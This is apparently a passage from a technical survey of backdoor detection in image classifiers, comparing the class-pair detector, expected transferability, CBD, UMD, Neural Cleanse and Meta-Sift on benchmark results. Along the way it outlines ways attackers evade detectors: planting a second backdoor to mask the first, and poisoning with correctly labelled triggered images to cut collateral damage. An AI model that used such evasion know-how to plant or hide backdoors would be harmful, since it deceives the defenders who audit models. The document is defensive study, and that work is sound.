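The absence of false alarms at the 0.05 threshold is weak evidence, because a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still raise none on 25 clean networks about 28% of the time. The absence at 0.2 is stronger evidence, since a test with a 20% rate would raise none less than once in 200 attempts. Xiang and colleagues attribute the result to few of the clean networks' reciprocals lying in the tail that the Gamma distribution predicted. The average $p$ for clean networks was 0.59 instead of 0.5, so the test was somewhat more conservative than its threshold implied.

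The second column does not change because the detector did flag the two missing networks. The researchers counted a detection only if the detector identified both the right source class and the right target class. In these two cases it identified the right target but the wrong source, a class with heavy collateral damage. If only the target has to be right, it detected all 25.

If the defender uses the optional correction for classes that the network already confuses, the detector adds the head start $d_0$ to the perturbation size before taking the reciprocal. With a size of 0.40 and a head start of 0.20, the reciprocal drops from 2.5 to about 1.7.

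At the strictest threshold, the corrected version caught 24 of the 25 four-pixel attacks, compared with 21 without the correction. This is a little surprising, because the correction is meant to prevent false alarms. It probably helps by lowering the reciprocals of easily confused clean pairs, which shortens the fitted tail and leaves the backdoor further outside it. The correction could also hurt detection, because automobiles and trucks are easy to confuse and it may lower the reciprocal of the poisoned pair.

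### When the other pairs are no yardstick

The test only works if there are enough pairs and most of them are clean. A classifier with two classes, such as "diseased" and "healthy", has only two ordered pairs. Setting one aside leaves a single value, which cannot determine the two parameters of a Gamma distribution. Neural Cleanse uses a different outlier rule but also needs more than two classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that its score for a two-class network is always 0.67, below the alarm level of 2.

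Detection can fail when there are several target classes, even with plenty of class pairs. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) built ten five-class problems from CIFAR-10. For each problem, they trained one network with no attack, one with one attack and one with two. The class-pair detector detected all ten networks with one attack but none of the ten with two.

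Five classes give 20 pairs, and the detector sets aside four of them. Two triggers aimed at different targets can affect eight pairs, so four abnormal values may remain among the 16 that are supposed to represent clean pairs. These would stretch the tail, as abnormal values did in the fit to all 90 values. An attacker who knows about the test could therefore plant a second backdoor to hide the first.

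### A fixed threshold: expected transferability

The method in the 2022 paper tests each class separately using expected transferability (ET), whose threshold does not depend on the other classes. In a two-class network, let $x$ be a clean image of class $i$ and $y$ another image of the same class. Suppose a change moves $x$ into the other class and is close to the smallest change that does so. The change transfers from $x$ to $y$ if it also moves $y$ into the other class. ET is the probability that at least one near-minimal change for a random image $X$ transfers to another random image $Y$ of the same class.

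A backdoor should make this probability high. The trigger is a small change that works on almost every image, so a search on one automobile image should often find a similar change that also works on other automobiles. Without a backdoor, the smallest change that works on one image depends on that image's position near the class boundary and usually fails on others.

The threshold is one half, and the argument for it is short. For two random images there are four possibilities: changes transfer in both directions, in neither, only from $X$ to $Y$, or only from $Y$ to $X$. The last two are equally likely, because the images are drawn in the same way. If $P_{\text{MT}}$ is the probability of transfer in both directions and $P_{\text{NT}}$ the probability of transfer in neither, then

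$$\text{ET} = P_{\text{MT}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - P_{\text{MT}} - P_{\text{NT}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{MT}} - P_{\text{NT}})$$

ET is therefore above one half exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than transfer in neither.

That much is proved for any network, but the claim that clean networks stay below one half is mostly empirical. Xiang and colleagues took 50 pairs of images from each of six clean networks and searched for a change that would move both images at once. For most pairs, this change had to be larger than the change either image needed alone, which suggests that the smaller changes would not have transferred. They also proved that ET is at most one half for clean data in a simplified classifier, because transfer in both directions has probability zero there. A change made for an image deep inside its class can also move a shallower image,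 but a change made for the shallower image cannot move the deeper one.

To estimate ET, the detector starts from a random point and searches for a near-minimal change that causes a clean image to be misclassified. It applies that change to the other images of the class and records which ones are also misclassified. It repeats this from new starting points until four attempts in a row add no new images, then does the same for every other clean image in the class. For example, if the changes found for one automobile image cause 15 of the 19 others to be misclassified, that image scores 0.79. The estimate is the average score over all the automobile images.

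The tests covered 145 two-class problems from six image collections, with 20 clean images per class. They used separate searches for additive triggers and patches. A detection counted only if the detector found every target class.

| | Search for additive triggers | Search for patches |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked networks detected | 136 of 145 | 103 of 105 |
| Clean networks cleared | 145 of 145 | 131 of 145 |

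These are good results for a problem on which the earlier test cannot run. But a defender who does not know the type of trigger would have to run both searches and accept the patch search's false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. When the detector missed an attack, the search had typically failed to recover the main features of the trigger, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

ET's advantage over size is that one threshold works for every collection. Size also separated target classes from clean ones fairly well within a single collection, but the right cut-off differed between collections, partly because larger images need larger patches. A defender with no reference networks would not know which cut-off to use.

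For more than two classes, the detector tests each class as a possible target, using the pooled images of all the other classes. On the five-class problems, it flagged all ten networks with one attack, all ten with two, and none of the ten clean ones. In a smaller test on networks with 10 or 100 classes, the highest ET of any class was between 0.65 and 0.99 for nine networks with one to three attacks, and at most 0.27 for three clean networks.

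Pooling works less well when the attack has a single source class and little collateral damage. If only automobiles respond to the trigger in a ten-class network, the trigger changes the predicted class of only a ninth of the pooled images. Most pairs drawn from the pool would then behave as they do in a clean network, so ET could stay well below one half.

#### Comparing the network with other networks

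In *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), the defender trains a small number of networks on the clean set, computes a score for each, and flags the inspected network if its score is higher than nearly all of theirs. To compute the score, the detector takes one image per class, adds random noise to each many times and records how often the network predicts each class. It averages these frequencies over the images and keeps the highest average. A clean ten-class network should score close to 0.1, while a faint, robust trigger makes the network classify more noisy images as the target class, which raises the score.

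For triggers with an L2 norm of at most 0.75, this method detected 98% of attacked CIFAR-10 networks and falsely flagged 6% of clean ones. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, it detected 72% and falsely flagged 10%. Networks trained on so little data have erratic scores, and the researchers sometimes had to discard up to a fifth of the highest ones to keep the alarm threshold from rising too high. They did not address attacks with several triggers or targets, so the method does not help with the two-attack problem.

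### Finding the suspects first: UMD

A single trigger can also send different source classes to different target classes. An attacker might train a network to label triggered automobiles as trucks, triggered cats as frogs and triggered ships as deer. *UMD* (Unsupervised Model Detection; Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) is designed to detect such attacks. It still compares pairs of source and target classes within one network, but it first works out which pairs might be part of the same attack.

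The method first runs the usual search for every pair, then applies each resulting change to the images of the other pairs. For two pairs $a$ and $b$, the transferability $T_{ab}$ is the fraction of images from $b$'s source class that the classifier assigns to $b$'s target class after the change found for $a$ is applied. If (automobile, truck) and (cat, frog) share a trigger, the change that turns automobiles into trucks should also turn cats into frogs. A clean pair may need only a small change because its two classes look alike, but there is no particular reason to expect that change to turn cats into frogs.

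UMD looks for a group of pairs $A$ that maximises

$$H(A) = \min_{a\in A}\frac{\sum_{b\in A\setminus a}(T_{ab}+T_{ba})}{2(|A|-1)} \;-\; \max_{a\notin A}\frac{\sum_{b\in A}T_{ba}}{|A|}$$

The first term is the average transferability between the group and its most weakly connected member. The second is the average transferability from the group to the outside pair it transfers to best. A high score requires strong links inside the group and weak links to every pair outside it. Without the second term, UMD would tend to choose only the two best-matched pairs and miss the rest of the attack. UMD starts the group with two pairs and adds one at a time, using each source class only once.

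The procedure always finds some group, even in a clean network, so UMD still has to test whether the group's perturbation sizes are abnormal. It subtracts the median reciprocal size outside the group from the median inside it, then divides by a measure of spread calculated only from the outside pairs. The pairs in the group therefore cannot distort the measure of spread, and because the test uses the group's median, one naturally small size in the group cannot trigger a detection alone.

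The threshold rises with the number $N$ of outside pairs:

$$\theta = \Phi^{-1}\big((1-\beta)^{1/N}\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and $\beta$ is the intended false-alarm rate. The threshold depends on the number of outside pairs because, as in the Gamma test, the largest of many ordinary values tends to be larger than the largest of a few. With $\beta = 0.05$, the threshold is about 3.2 standard deviations for 85 outside pairs and about 4.0 for 1,780.

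Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with other detectors on 280 attacked networks and 30 clean ones. They used CIFAR-10, Imagenette (ten classes of ImageNet) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The attacks ranged from one target class to a different target for every class. K-Arm is the bandit method of Shen and colleagues. Each cell gives the average detection rate, followed by the number of clean networks correctly judged clean.

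| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-RED | 41%, 7 of 10 | 51%, 2 of 10 | 27%, 8 of 10 |
| Neural Cleanse | 31%, 6 of 10 | 42%, 9 of 10 | 30%, 9 of 10 |
| K-Arm | 74% | 87% | 77% |
| UMD | 91%, 9 of 10 | 91%, 9 of 10 | 85%, 8 of 10 |

K-Arm has no separate count of false alarms because the researchers set its threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate overall, using knowledge of which networks were clean. A real defender would not have that knowledge, and UMD does not require it. But UMD raised four false alarms on 30 clean networks, more than the one or two expected at a 5% rate.

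The comparison puts PT-RED, the class-pair detector, at a disadvantage. Nearly half of the attacked networks had patch triggers, which its additive search was not built to find, and it had 10 clean images per class instead of the 100 in its original CIFAR-10 tests. Its false alarms are more worrying. In 2020 it flagged none of the 25 clean CIFAR-10 networks, but here it flagged three of ten, along with eight of ten clean traffic-sign networks.

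Another experiment suggests how much UMD depends on transferability. Without the grouping step, a median-based outlier test on the sizes alone caught every attacked network on CIFAR-10 but also flagged all ten clean ones. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% did not clear any of them. Small sizes were too common among clean pairs in these networks to be evidence of an attack.

UMD can also detect several triggers by repeating the grouping step. In ten networks with three triggers each, it identified 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly reported two groups of clean pairs.

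Attacks with only one source class and one target class are harder for UMD, since there is no second poisoned pair to transfer to. UMD still detected eight of ten, because collateral damage had in effect created extra backdoor pairs. An attacker may be able to prevent these extra pairs. In their 2020 paper on the class-pair detector, Xiang and colleagues suggested adding triggered images from the other classes to the training set with their correct labels, so that the network learns to ignore the trigger on everything except automobiles.

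## Is it better to search by class pair or by target class?

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each possible target class, while the class-pair detector runs one for each pair. Which search is better depends mostly on how many classes the trigger works on. Searching by target class works well if the trigger works on nearly all of them, but usually misses the attack if it works on only one. In tests of the one-class case from 2020, the class-pair detector did far better.

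### How Neural Cleanse works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern that makes a network assign images of any class to the target class. Such a pattern creates a shortcut from every other class, so an unusually small change should move all the images into the target class. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), methods that reconstruct triggers generally share this assumption.

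For each class $t$, Neural Cleanse takes the clean images of all the other classes and fits one mask $m$ and one pattern $u$ to them:

$$\min_{m,\,u}\ \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{D}_t}\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot u),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The change follows the formula for a pasted patch, except that mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust them. The second term penalises large masks, measured by the sum of the mask values, so a trigger that completely replaces 16 pixels has a size of 16. A higher $\lambda$ gives smaller masks but moves fewer images into class $t$. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in that class.

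A ten-class network yields ten mask sizes. Neural Cleanse looks for outliers among them using the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

1. Find the median of the mask sizes.
2. Calculate how far each size is from that median. The median of these distances is the MAD.
3. Multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
4. Divide each class's distance by the result to get its anomaly index. Report a class as a target if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

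Suppose the ten mask sizes are 15, 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 85. The median is 71 and the MAD is 6, which becomes 8.9 after the multiplication. The smallest mask is 56 below the median, so its index is 6.3 and the detector raises an alarm. Any mask smaller than about 53 would also have triggered the alarm.

A few extreme values hardly affect a median, so this rule can work with several target classes, unlike the class-pair detector's test. Wang and colleagues could still detect backdoors when three of the ten classes in a digit recogniser were targets, each with its own trigger.

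One weakness of the rule is that its threshold doesn't depend on the number of classes. If the perturbation sizes for clean classes followed a normal distribution, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median, and the chance that at least one of ten would do so is about 21%. The class-pair test adjusts for the number of pairs. In a ten-class network, it also has 81 values for estimating the usual spread, while Neural Cleanse has only nine besides the suspect's.

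### Its first results

Wang and colleagues compared six backdoored networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, with their clean counterparts. In four of the backdoored networks, the trigger was a white square that covered about 1% of the image and appeared in at least 10% of the training images. The other two were face recognisers from an earlier attack, with triggers covering 7% of the image. The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one.

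The method found the right target class in all six. It also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a face recogniser with 1,283 people, and one class in another with 2,622. The researchers did not consider this a serious problem, because retraining the network to resist the falsely reported triggers lowered its accuracy by less than 1%.

For the white squares, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place and was somewhat smaller than the original, with a size of 12 instead of 16 in the digit recogniser, for example. For the other two networks, the search found a more compact pattern that activated the same backdoor. This pattern appeared in a different place and was between a sixth and an eleventh of the original trigger's size.

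The Neural Cleanse paper already proposed searching every pair of classes, as an extension to its main method. That method would struggle if the trigger worked only on some source classes. The pairwise search succeeded in its one test, on a digit recogniser with a single source class, and the paper left a fuller evaluation to later work.

### The comparison on 100 networks

In 2020, Xiang and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, in four groups of 25. Both detectors had 100 clean images per class. The table shows how many networks each method judged correctly. The last three rows are variants of Neural Cleanse that the researchers tried in case the default setting was a poor choice.

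| Method | Four pixels, one source class | Chessboard, one source class | Chessboard, nine source classes | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-pair detector | 23 (92%) | 23 (92%) | 25 (100%) | 25 (100%) |
| Neural Cleanse, default | 9 (36%) | 4 (16%) | 25 (100%) | 21 (84%) |
| L2 norm instead of L1 | 14 (56%) | 16 (64%) | 25 (100%) | 18 (72%) |
| Lower penalty on mask size | 10 (40%) | 7 (28%) | 25 (100%) | 19 (76%) |
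| Target fraction 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 9 (36%) | 4 (16%) | 22 (88%) | 24 (96%) |

Neural Cleanse's scores for clean networks overlapped with its scores for the chessboard attacks with one source class, so no alarm threshold, even a lower one, could have separated the two groups.

The inventors of one of the methods ran the comparison, and they tested the rival method, Neural Cleanse, on triggers it wasn't designed to find. Neural Cleanse looks for a small area of replaced pixels, whereas the chessboard pattern slightly brightens half the pixels in the image. But Neural Cleanse caught all 25 networks with the same pattern when the attack had nine source classes, so this mismatch can't be the main reason for its misses. Neural Cleanse can imitate the pattern with a very faint mask. To brighten a mid-grey pixel by 0.005, a white pattern needs a mask value of about 0.01, which over half of the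 1,024 pixels gives a total mask size of only about 5.

The scoring also favoured Neural Cleanse, which only had to name the target class and not the source.

The gap in detection for single-source attacks is far too large to be luck, but the evidence on false alarms is weaker. The class-pair detector raised no false alarms on 25 clean networks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The default version of Neural Cleanse raised only four on the same networks. If the two methods were equally prone to false alarms, all four would come from Neural Cleanse by chance one time in 16. In harsher tests that Yang and colleagues published in December 2025, both methods flagged many clean networks as backdoored.

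### Why the pooled search misses a single source class

Suppose only automobiles respond to the trigger. To test "truck" as a target, Neural Cleanse pools 900 images, 100 from each of the other nine classes. The attacker's trigger causes about 98 of the automobiles to be misclassified as "truck", which is 11% of the pool. With a target fraction of 0.8, the search has to get 720 images misclassified, so it needs another 622 from the eight classes that have no backdoor. That takes a change about as large as any other target class would need, so the mask for "truck" doesn't look unusual. The search for the pair (automobile, truck) only needs 80 automobiles to be misclassified, and the trigger is enough to do that.

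Lowering the target fraction to 0.5 reduces the requirement to 450 images, still far more than 98. In the comparison, this change didn't help Neural Cleanse find any more of the single-source attacks. TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse for small patches in the corners of an image, keeps the assumption that every other class is a source.

How much this matters depends on whether attackers would really limit themselves to a few source classes. Xiang and colleagues argue that they would, because more source classes mean more doctored images and a greater risk of discovery. Their experiment doesn't support this very well, because the attacks with nine source classes used 900 doctored images and those with one used 1,000. A better reason, from their L-RED paper, is that collecting images of every class may be impractical when there are many. An attacker may also need only one source class.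 For example, someone who wants cars to ignore stop signs doesn't need to change how a network classifies other signs.

### Collateral damage

An attack with one source class often causes collateral damage, in which images from other classes are also misclassified as the target class. Xiang and colleagues measured this damage in the 50 networks with a single source class by adding the attacker's trigger to test images from each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target.

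Other groups have also found that a backdoor planted using images from one class can affect other classes. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned a traffic-sign classifier with 200 images from one class, and the trigger then sent 54.6% of images from all classes to the target. This rose to only 67.1% with 2,000 poisoned images from one class, but to 95.8% when the 2,000 were spread over ten classes. In the 2025 tests by Yang and colleagues, average collateral damage for CIFAR-10 attacks with one source class was 54% for a pasted patch, 58% for a chessboard pattern, and below 4% for a trigger that slightly warps the image.

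One explanation is that the network learns to treat the trigger as evidence for the target class regardless of what else is in the picture. Tang and colleagues pasted their trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the classes, and the network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target. Xiang and colleagues suggest that resemblance to the source class also matters. In one group of attacks in their L-RED tests, the source class was "plane", and birds and ships had more collateral damage than the other classes. This may be partly because photographs of all three often have large areas of blue.

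Collateral damage makes the target class easier to identify than the source. Suppose a trigger meant for automobiles also works on ships and horses. The searches for (automobile, truck), (ship, truck) and (horse, truck) might find perturbations of size 0.18, 0.17 and 0.19. All three are much smaller than the perturbations for clean pairs, and all three have "truck" as the target. But the ship perturbation is the smallest, so the detector would choose the wrong source, as it did in the two chessboard attacks counted as misses. Every wrong source class it chose in the comparison had a collateral damage rate above 88%.

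For the same reason, the detector can't easily distinguish an attack with one source class and heavy collateral damage from an attack with several source classes. Xiang and colleagues therefore report only the most suspicious pair, and a defender can be more confident about its target class than about its source class.

Collateral damage also helps Neural Cleanse, because it makes an attack with one source class behave more like the attacks the method assumes. Yang and colleagues reduced collateral damage by adding correctly labelled images with the trigger to the training set. For a one-pixel trigger, collateral damage fell from 36% to 4%. Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell from 78% to 10%, while the class-pair detector's rate fell only from 100% to 84%. But the type of trigger can matter more than the number of source classes. For an ordinary pasted patch with one source class, Neural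 Cleanse detected 94% of attacks and the class-pair detector only 10%.

### Running time and look-alike classes

On CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues measured 698 seconds for the class-pair detector and 912 for Neural Cleanse, but both searches used all their clean images at every step. If each step instead uses a batch of fixed size, a step takes as long for one pair as for one target class. With $K$ classes and the same number of steps per search, scanning by pair then takes $K-1$ times as long. Wang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both say that scanning by pair multiplies the running time by roughly the number of classes. For a face recogniser with 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Searching all 1.6 million pairs at the same speed would take about nine months.

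A search by pair is also more likely to mistake a natural resemblance for a backdoor. Shen and colleagues give an example from a clean TrojAI network that classified artificial traffic signs. A small change to one sign made it resemble the central symbol of another, and the network confused the two. They say this rarely happens when the search covers all the source classes together. This is plausible because a change that makes one sign look like a similar one is unlikely to work on all the others.

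Their remedy is to run each promising search in both directions. If two classes look alike, a small change should turn either into the other. A backdoor from automobiles to trucks doesn't make it easier to turn trucks into automobiles, so a large difference in the size of the change needed in each direction suggests an attack. This check raised the accuracy of their pair-based scanner on three rounds of TrojAI models from 78% to 89%.

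### The same triggers with fewer images

The L-RED tests of 2020 compare the two ways of searching more fairly, because both searches looked for additive triggers, the only kind the attacks used. Xiang and colleagues gave each method eight clean images per class. The table shows how many of ten networks each method judged correctly. The weighted search is L-RED, which starts with all the source classes and gradually concentrates on those the perturbation affects.

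| Networks | By pair | By target class | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image trigger, 1 source class | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Whole-image trigger, 3 source classes | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Whole-image trigger, 9 source classes | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Four-pixel trigger, 1 source class | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Four-pixel trigger, 3 source classes | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Four-pixel trigger, 9 source classes | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Clean | 7 | 10 | 10 |

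Searching by target class again detected every attack with nine source classes and did poorly on attacks with one, this time without any mismatch in the type of trigger. Overall, it found 37 of the 60 attacks, compared with 29 for searching by pair, and raised no false alarms. A pair search has only eight images to misclassify, so even a clean pair may need just a small change, and the backdoor pair stands out less. Searching by target class pools the images from the nine other classes, which gives each search 72. The class-pair detector's advantage in the larger comparison therefore depended partly on having 100 clean images per class.

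The weighted search uses the larger pool and can still find a single source class. Xiang and colleagues tested it only on faint additive triggers and left extending it to visible patches for later work.

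## Why does the search need clean images that were held out?

The evidence for a backdoor is that one small change makes the network misclassify nearly every image of a class, so the class-pair detector needs images to test changes on. Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender has a clean set that covers every class, contains no triggers and was not used to train the network. Each condition prevents a different error.

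### What the clean images do

The detector applies each trial perturbation to the clean images and counts how many move into the target class. It also uses these images to compute the gradient for the next step. One image per class would not be enough, because a tiny perturbation can move almost any single image into another class, so the poisoned pair of classes would no longer stand out.

The optional correction also needs the clean set, to measure how often the network confuses two classes before the search perturbs any images.

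Finally, clean images show how the network behaves without a trigger. If it classifies an unaltered picture of an automobile correctly but classifies the same picture plus $v$ as a truck, then $v$ caused the switch. An image that already contains the trigger can't provide this comparison.

The search for (automobile, truck) uses only the automobile images. This matters a lot when something is wrong with the set.

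### If some images contain the trigger

Suppose 30 of the defender's 100 automobile images contain the attacker's trigger but have the correct label, "automobile". This could happen with road signs if the defender photographs signs that already have the attacker's sticker on them. The network already classifies those 30 images as trucks, so the number classified as trucks starts at about 31 instead of 2. The search then needs to turn only about 50 of the other 70 into trucks. In the invented example from earlier, it would stop at a perturbation size of about 0.16 instead of 0.18.

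This makes the poisoned pair look slightly more suspicious, which is harmless by itself. But the correction for confused classes would treat the 30 images as ordinary confusion. A straight line fitted to the invented numbers gives a head start of about 0.085, which raises the size to 0.25. That is far below the 1.20 for frogs, but in a closer case the correction could make the detector miss the backdoor. If 80 or more of the images contained the trigger, the search would stop immediately with $v = 0$, and the detector would have no estimate of the trigger and no reciprocal to test.

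Doctored images from a poisoned training set show automobiles but have the label "truck", so they would end up among the defender's truck images, which the search for (automobile, truck) doesn't use. They would affect only the nine searches that start from trucks, and would make most of those harder because the perturbation would have to overcome the trigger. Xiang and colleagues expect a few very large perturbations to have little effect on the statistical test, since the reciprocals of their sizes are close to zero. The class-pair detector should therefore tolerate some contamination of this kind, although this is an inference from the algorithm, not an experimental result.

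### If the images come from the training set

A network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, even if it gets 9% of new ones wrong. On training images, the starting fractions would therefore be close to zero even for cats and dogs, and the correction would have almost no effect. The network also tends to be more confident about training images, so the perturbation sizes found on them might not match those for new images.

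The training set may also contain the attacker's doctored images. In the running example, a random sample of 100 training images labelled "truck" would include about 17 doctored images of automobiles. A later section covers other problems with running the search on a possibly poisoned training set.

Using new images seems to matter less than using trigger-free ones. In their 2025 tests, Yang and colleagues took the detector's clean images from the training set and still detected many of the attacks. They knew these images were clean because they had built the attacks themselves, but a real defender can't be sure which training images are clean.

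### If a class or the labels are missing

Without any automobile images, the detector can't run the nine searches that start from automobiles. It can still search for changes that make the classifier label other classes as automobiles, because a search needs images only of its source class. If automobiles are the attacker's only source class, the detector can find the backdoor only when the trigger also happens to work on other classes.

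Missing labels are easier to deal with. Xiang and colleagues suggest sorting unlabelled images by the network's predictions, which works if the network makes few errors. Any automobile with a trigger would then go into the truck group, because the network classifies it as a truck, and it can't inflate the count there.

When images are grouped by the network's predictions, the detector can no longer measure ordinary confusion between classes. If the network mistakes ten cats for dogs, those ten images go into the dog group, so the starting fraction for (cat, dog) is always zero. Discarding misclassified images did little harm in the CIFAR-10 tests, but it might matter more for a network with many similar classes.

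Wrong labels can cause errors in both directions. Trucks mislabelled as automobiles give (automobile, truck) a head start, which could cause a false alarm in a clean network. Frogs mislabelled as automobiles can hide a backdoor if the trigger works only on automobiles. If a share $m$ of the group is mislabelled in this way and the trigger works on 98% of real automobiles, the trigger reaches the target fraction only if

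$$0.98\,(1-m) \ge 0.8$$

This holds for $m$ up to about 18%. With more mislabelled images, the search has to find a larger perturbation that also changes the predicted class of some of the frogs.

### How many images are enough?

Xiang and colleagues tested their detector with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 clean images per class on the 25 networks with four-pixel triggers. With 10 images per class, it detected more than 80% of the attacks. With more than 25 per class, the detection rate levelled off at a high value. By comparison, the attacker had used 1,000 doctored images.

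So few images are enough because the trigger works on almost every image in the source class. A trigger with a 97.8% success rate will move at least eight of ten randomly chosen automobiles 99.9% of the time. A small set is more likely to mislead the defender by making a clean pair look backdoored. A change that works on only half of all automobiles would, by luck, reach the 80% target on 19% of random sets of five images, 5% of sets of ten and 0.2% of sets of 25. The actual chance is higher because the search fits the change to the particular images it has.

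The size test covered only networks with a backdoor, so it gives no false-alarm rate for small sets. In the L-RED experiments, with eight images per class, the class-pair search missed many attacks and raised false alarms. The target fraction of 0.9 may have contributed. Moving seven of the eight images reaches only 0.875, so the search had to move all eight, and a single difficult image could determine the result. A defender with very few images should therefore check how many of them the search may leave unmoved.

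#### Why retraining needs more

Unlike retraining, detection uses the clean images only to reveal information about the trigger that is already in the network's weights, so it needs only enough images to do that. On CIFAR-10, each search adjusts 3,072 numbers, and the results only have to be accurate enough to distinguish the poisoned pair of classes from the rest.

Retraining adjusts the network's weights, and even a small network such as ResNet-20 has about 270,000 of them. The new weights must work for every class and on images outside the clean set. Training on clean images also does little to remove the backdoor directly, because none of them contains the trigger, so a network can classify them all correctly and still keep the backdoor.

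Repairing a backdoored model can take far more clean data than the few hundred images that a detector may need. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repaired backdoored CLIP models by finding changes that strongly disturbed the model's internal representation of an image and training the model to resist them. It used 20,000 ImageNet images and brought attack success below 1% in all 12 combinations of attack and model tested. For ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, it used 500,000 pairs of images and captions. CLIP is far larger than a CIFAR-10 classifier, so these numbers don't carry over directly to smaller models.

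### Fewer, altered and mislabelled images in the 2025 tests

Yang and colleagues varied the clean set for MMBD-CSO, a detector that uses clean images differently. It searches for an input that the network assigns to one class by the widest possible margin. It uses the clean images only to identify each class's normal features, so that the search can avoid those features.

The table shows the percentage of correct results on CIFAR-10, from ten networks per row with five runs each. In the last row, the attacker also added correctly labelled images with the trigger to reduce collateral damage.

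| Clean images per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean networks | 70 | 92 | 96 | 94 | 100 |
| Pasted patch | 84 | 96 | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| Pasted patch, less collateral damage | 44 | 68 | 70 | 66 | 72 |

With only one image per class, the false-alarm rate was 30%. Using five images instead of one made a large difference, and using more than five added little.

They also tested domain shift, in which the defender's images differ systematically from the training images. Randomly changing the colours of the clean images lowered detection of the ordinary patch from 96% to 94%, and blurring them left it at 96%. For the harder attack, detection stayed at 70% with changed colours and rose to 74% with blurring. Both changes are mild compared with using photographs from a different camera, country or season.

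Wrong labels also reduced detection only slightly. With 30% of the clean set mislabelled, detection fell from 96% to 90% for the ordinary patch and from 70% to 66% for the harder attack. The results for domain shift and mislabelling don't include clean networks, so they don't measure false alarms.

These results may be too optimistic for the class-pair detector. MMBD-CSO describes a class by averaging over its clean images, so a minority of bad ones changes the description only a little. The class-pair search has to move a fixed share of the images into another class. If 30% of them were mislabelled frogs, a trigger that works only on automobiles could not reach the 80% target. Domain shift could also make a network confuse more classes, so that clean pairs would need smaller changes.

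### How can anyone know that a set is clean?

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested what happens to several defences when poisoned images get into the supposedly clean set. The table shows four of these defences. The frequency detector looks for triggered images. MNTD trains hundreds of clean and backdoored networks on the clean set and learns to tell them apart. The defences in the last two rows repair a backdoored network, and one of them is the repair step of Neural Cleanse.

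| Defence | Measure | Pure set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% (1 image in 100) |
| MNTD | Score from 50 (guessing) to 100 (perfect) | 99.92 | 62.78 (10 in 1,000) |
| Neural Cleanse repair | Attack success afterwards | 18.83% | 62.67% (30 in 1,000) |
| I-BAU repair | Attack success afterwards | 12.58% | 81.82% (8 in 1,000) |

Contamination affects all four because they use the set for training. A repair that trains on poisoned images teaches the network the backdoor again, and MNTD's supposedly clean networks probably learn it too. The class-pair search doesn't train a network, so these figures don't show that it would fail in the same way. But they do show a clear risk for a defender who plans to use the same images for a repair after detecting a backdoor.

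Inspecting the images by hand is an obvious precaution. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each one 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned. Three inspectors checked the images for each of 16 attacks.

When the attack changed both the image and its label, the inspectors missed about 11% of the poisoned images. When it changed only the image and kept a correct label, they missed more than 86%. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images, so their performance on the second kind of attack was close to guessing. With 100 poisoned images among 1,000, inspection would reduce contamination from 10% to about 1.3% for the first kind of attack, but only to about 9.5% for the second. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger ones.

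### Sifting a clean set out of a suspect one

Zeng and colleagues propose Meta-Sift, a method for automatically selecting clean images from a poisoned collection. It relies on the expectation that a network trained only on clean images will do badly on poisoned ones. Such a network classifies a doctored automobile as an automobile, but the image is labelled "truck", so the loss is high.

The method gives each image $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves two nested problems:

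$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i (1-w_i)\,L_i(\theta^*) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i w_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

$L_i(\theta)$ is the loss on image $i$ for a network with parameters $\theta$. The inner problem trains a network mainly on images with high weight $w_i$. The outer problem chooses these image weights so that the network does as badly as possible on the remaining images. If poisoned images are a minority, the best split should put the clean images in the training part.

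Because trying every split would take far too long, Meta-Sift trains a small second network that sets each image's weight from its loss, and updates the two networks in turn during a single pass through the data. It repeats this to get several pairs of networks, then applies them to randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images. An image that gets a high weight in every version is more likely to be clean, so Meta-Sift averages the weights and keeps the images with the highest averages in each class.

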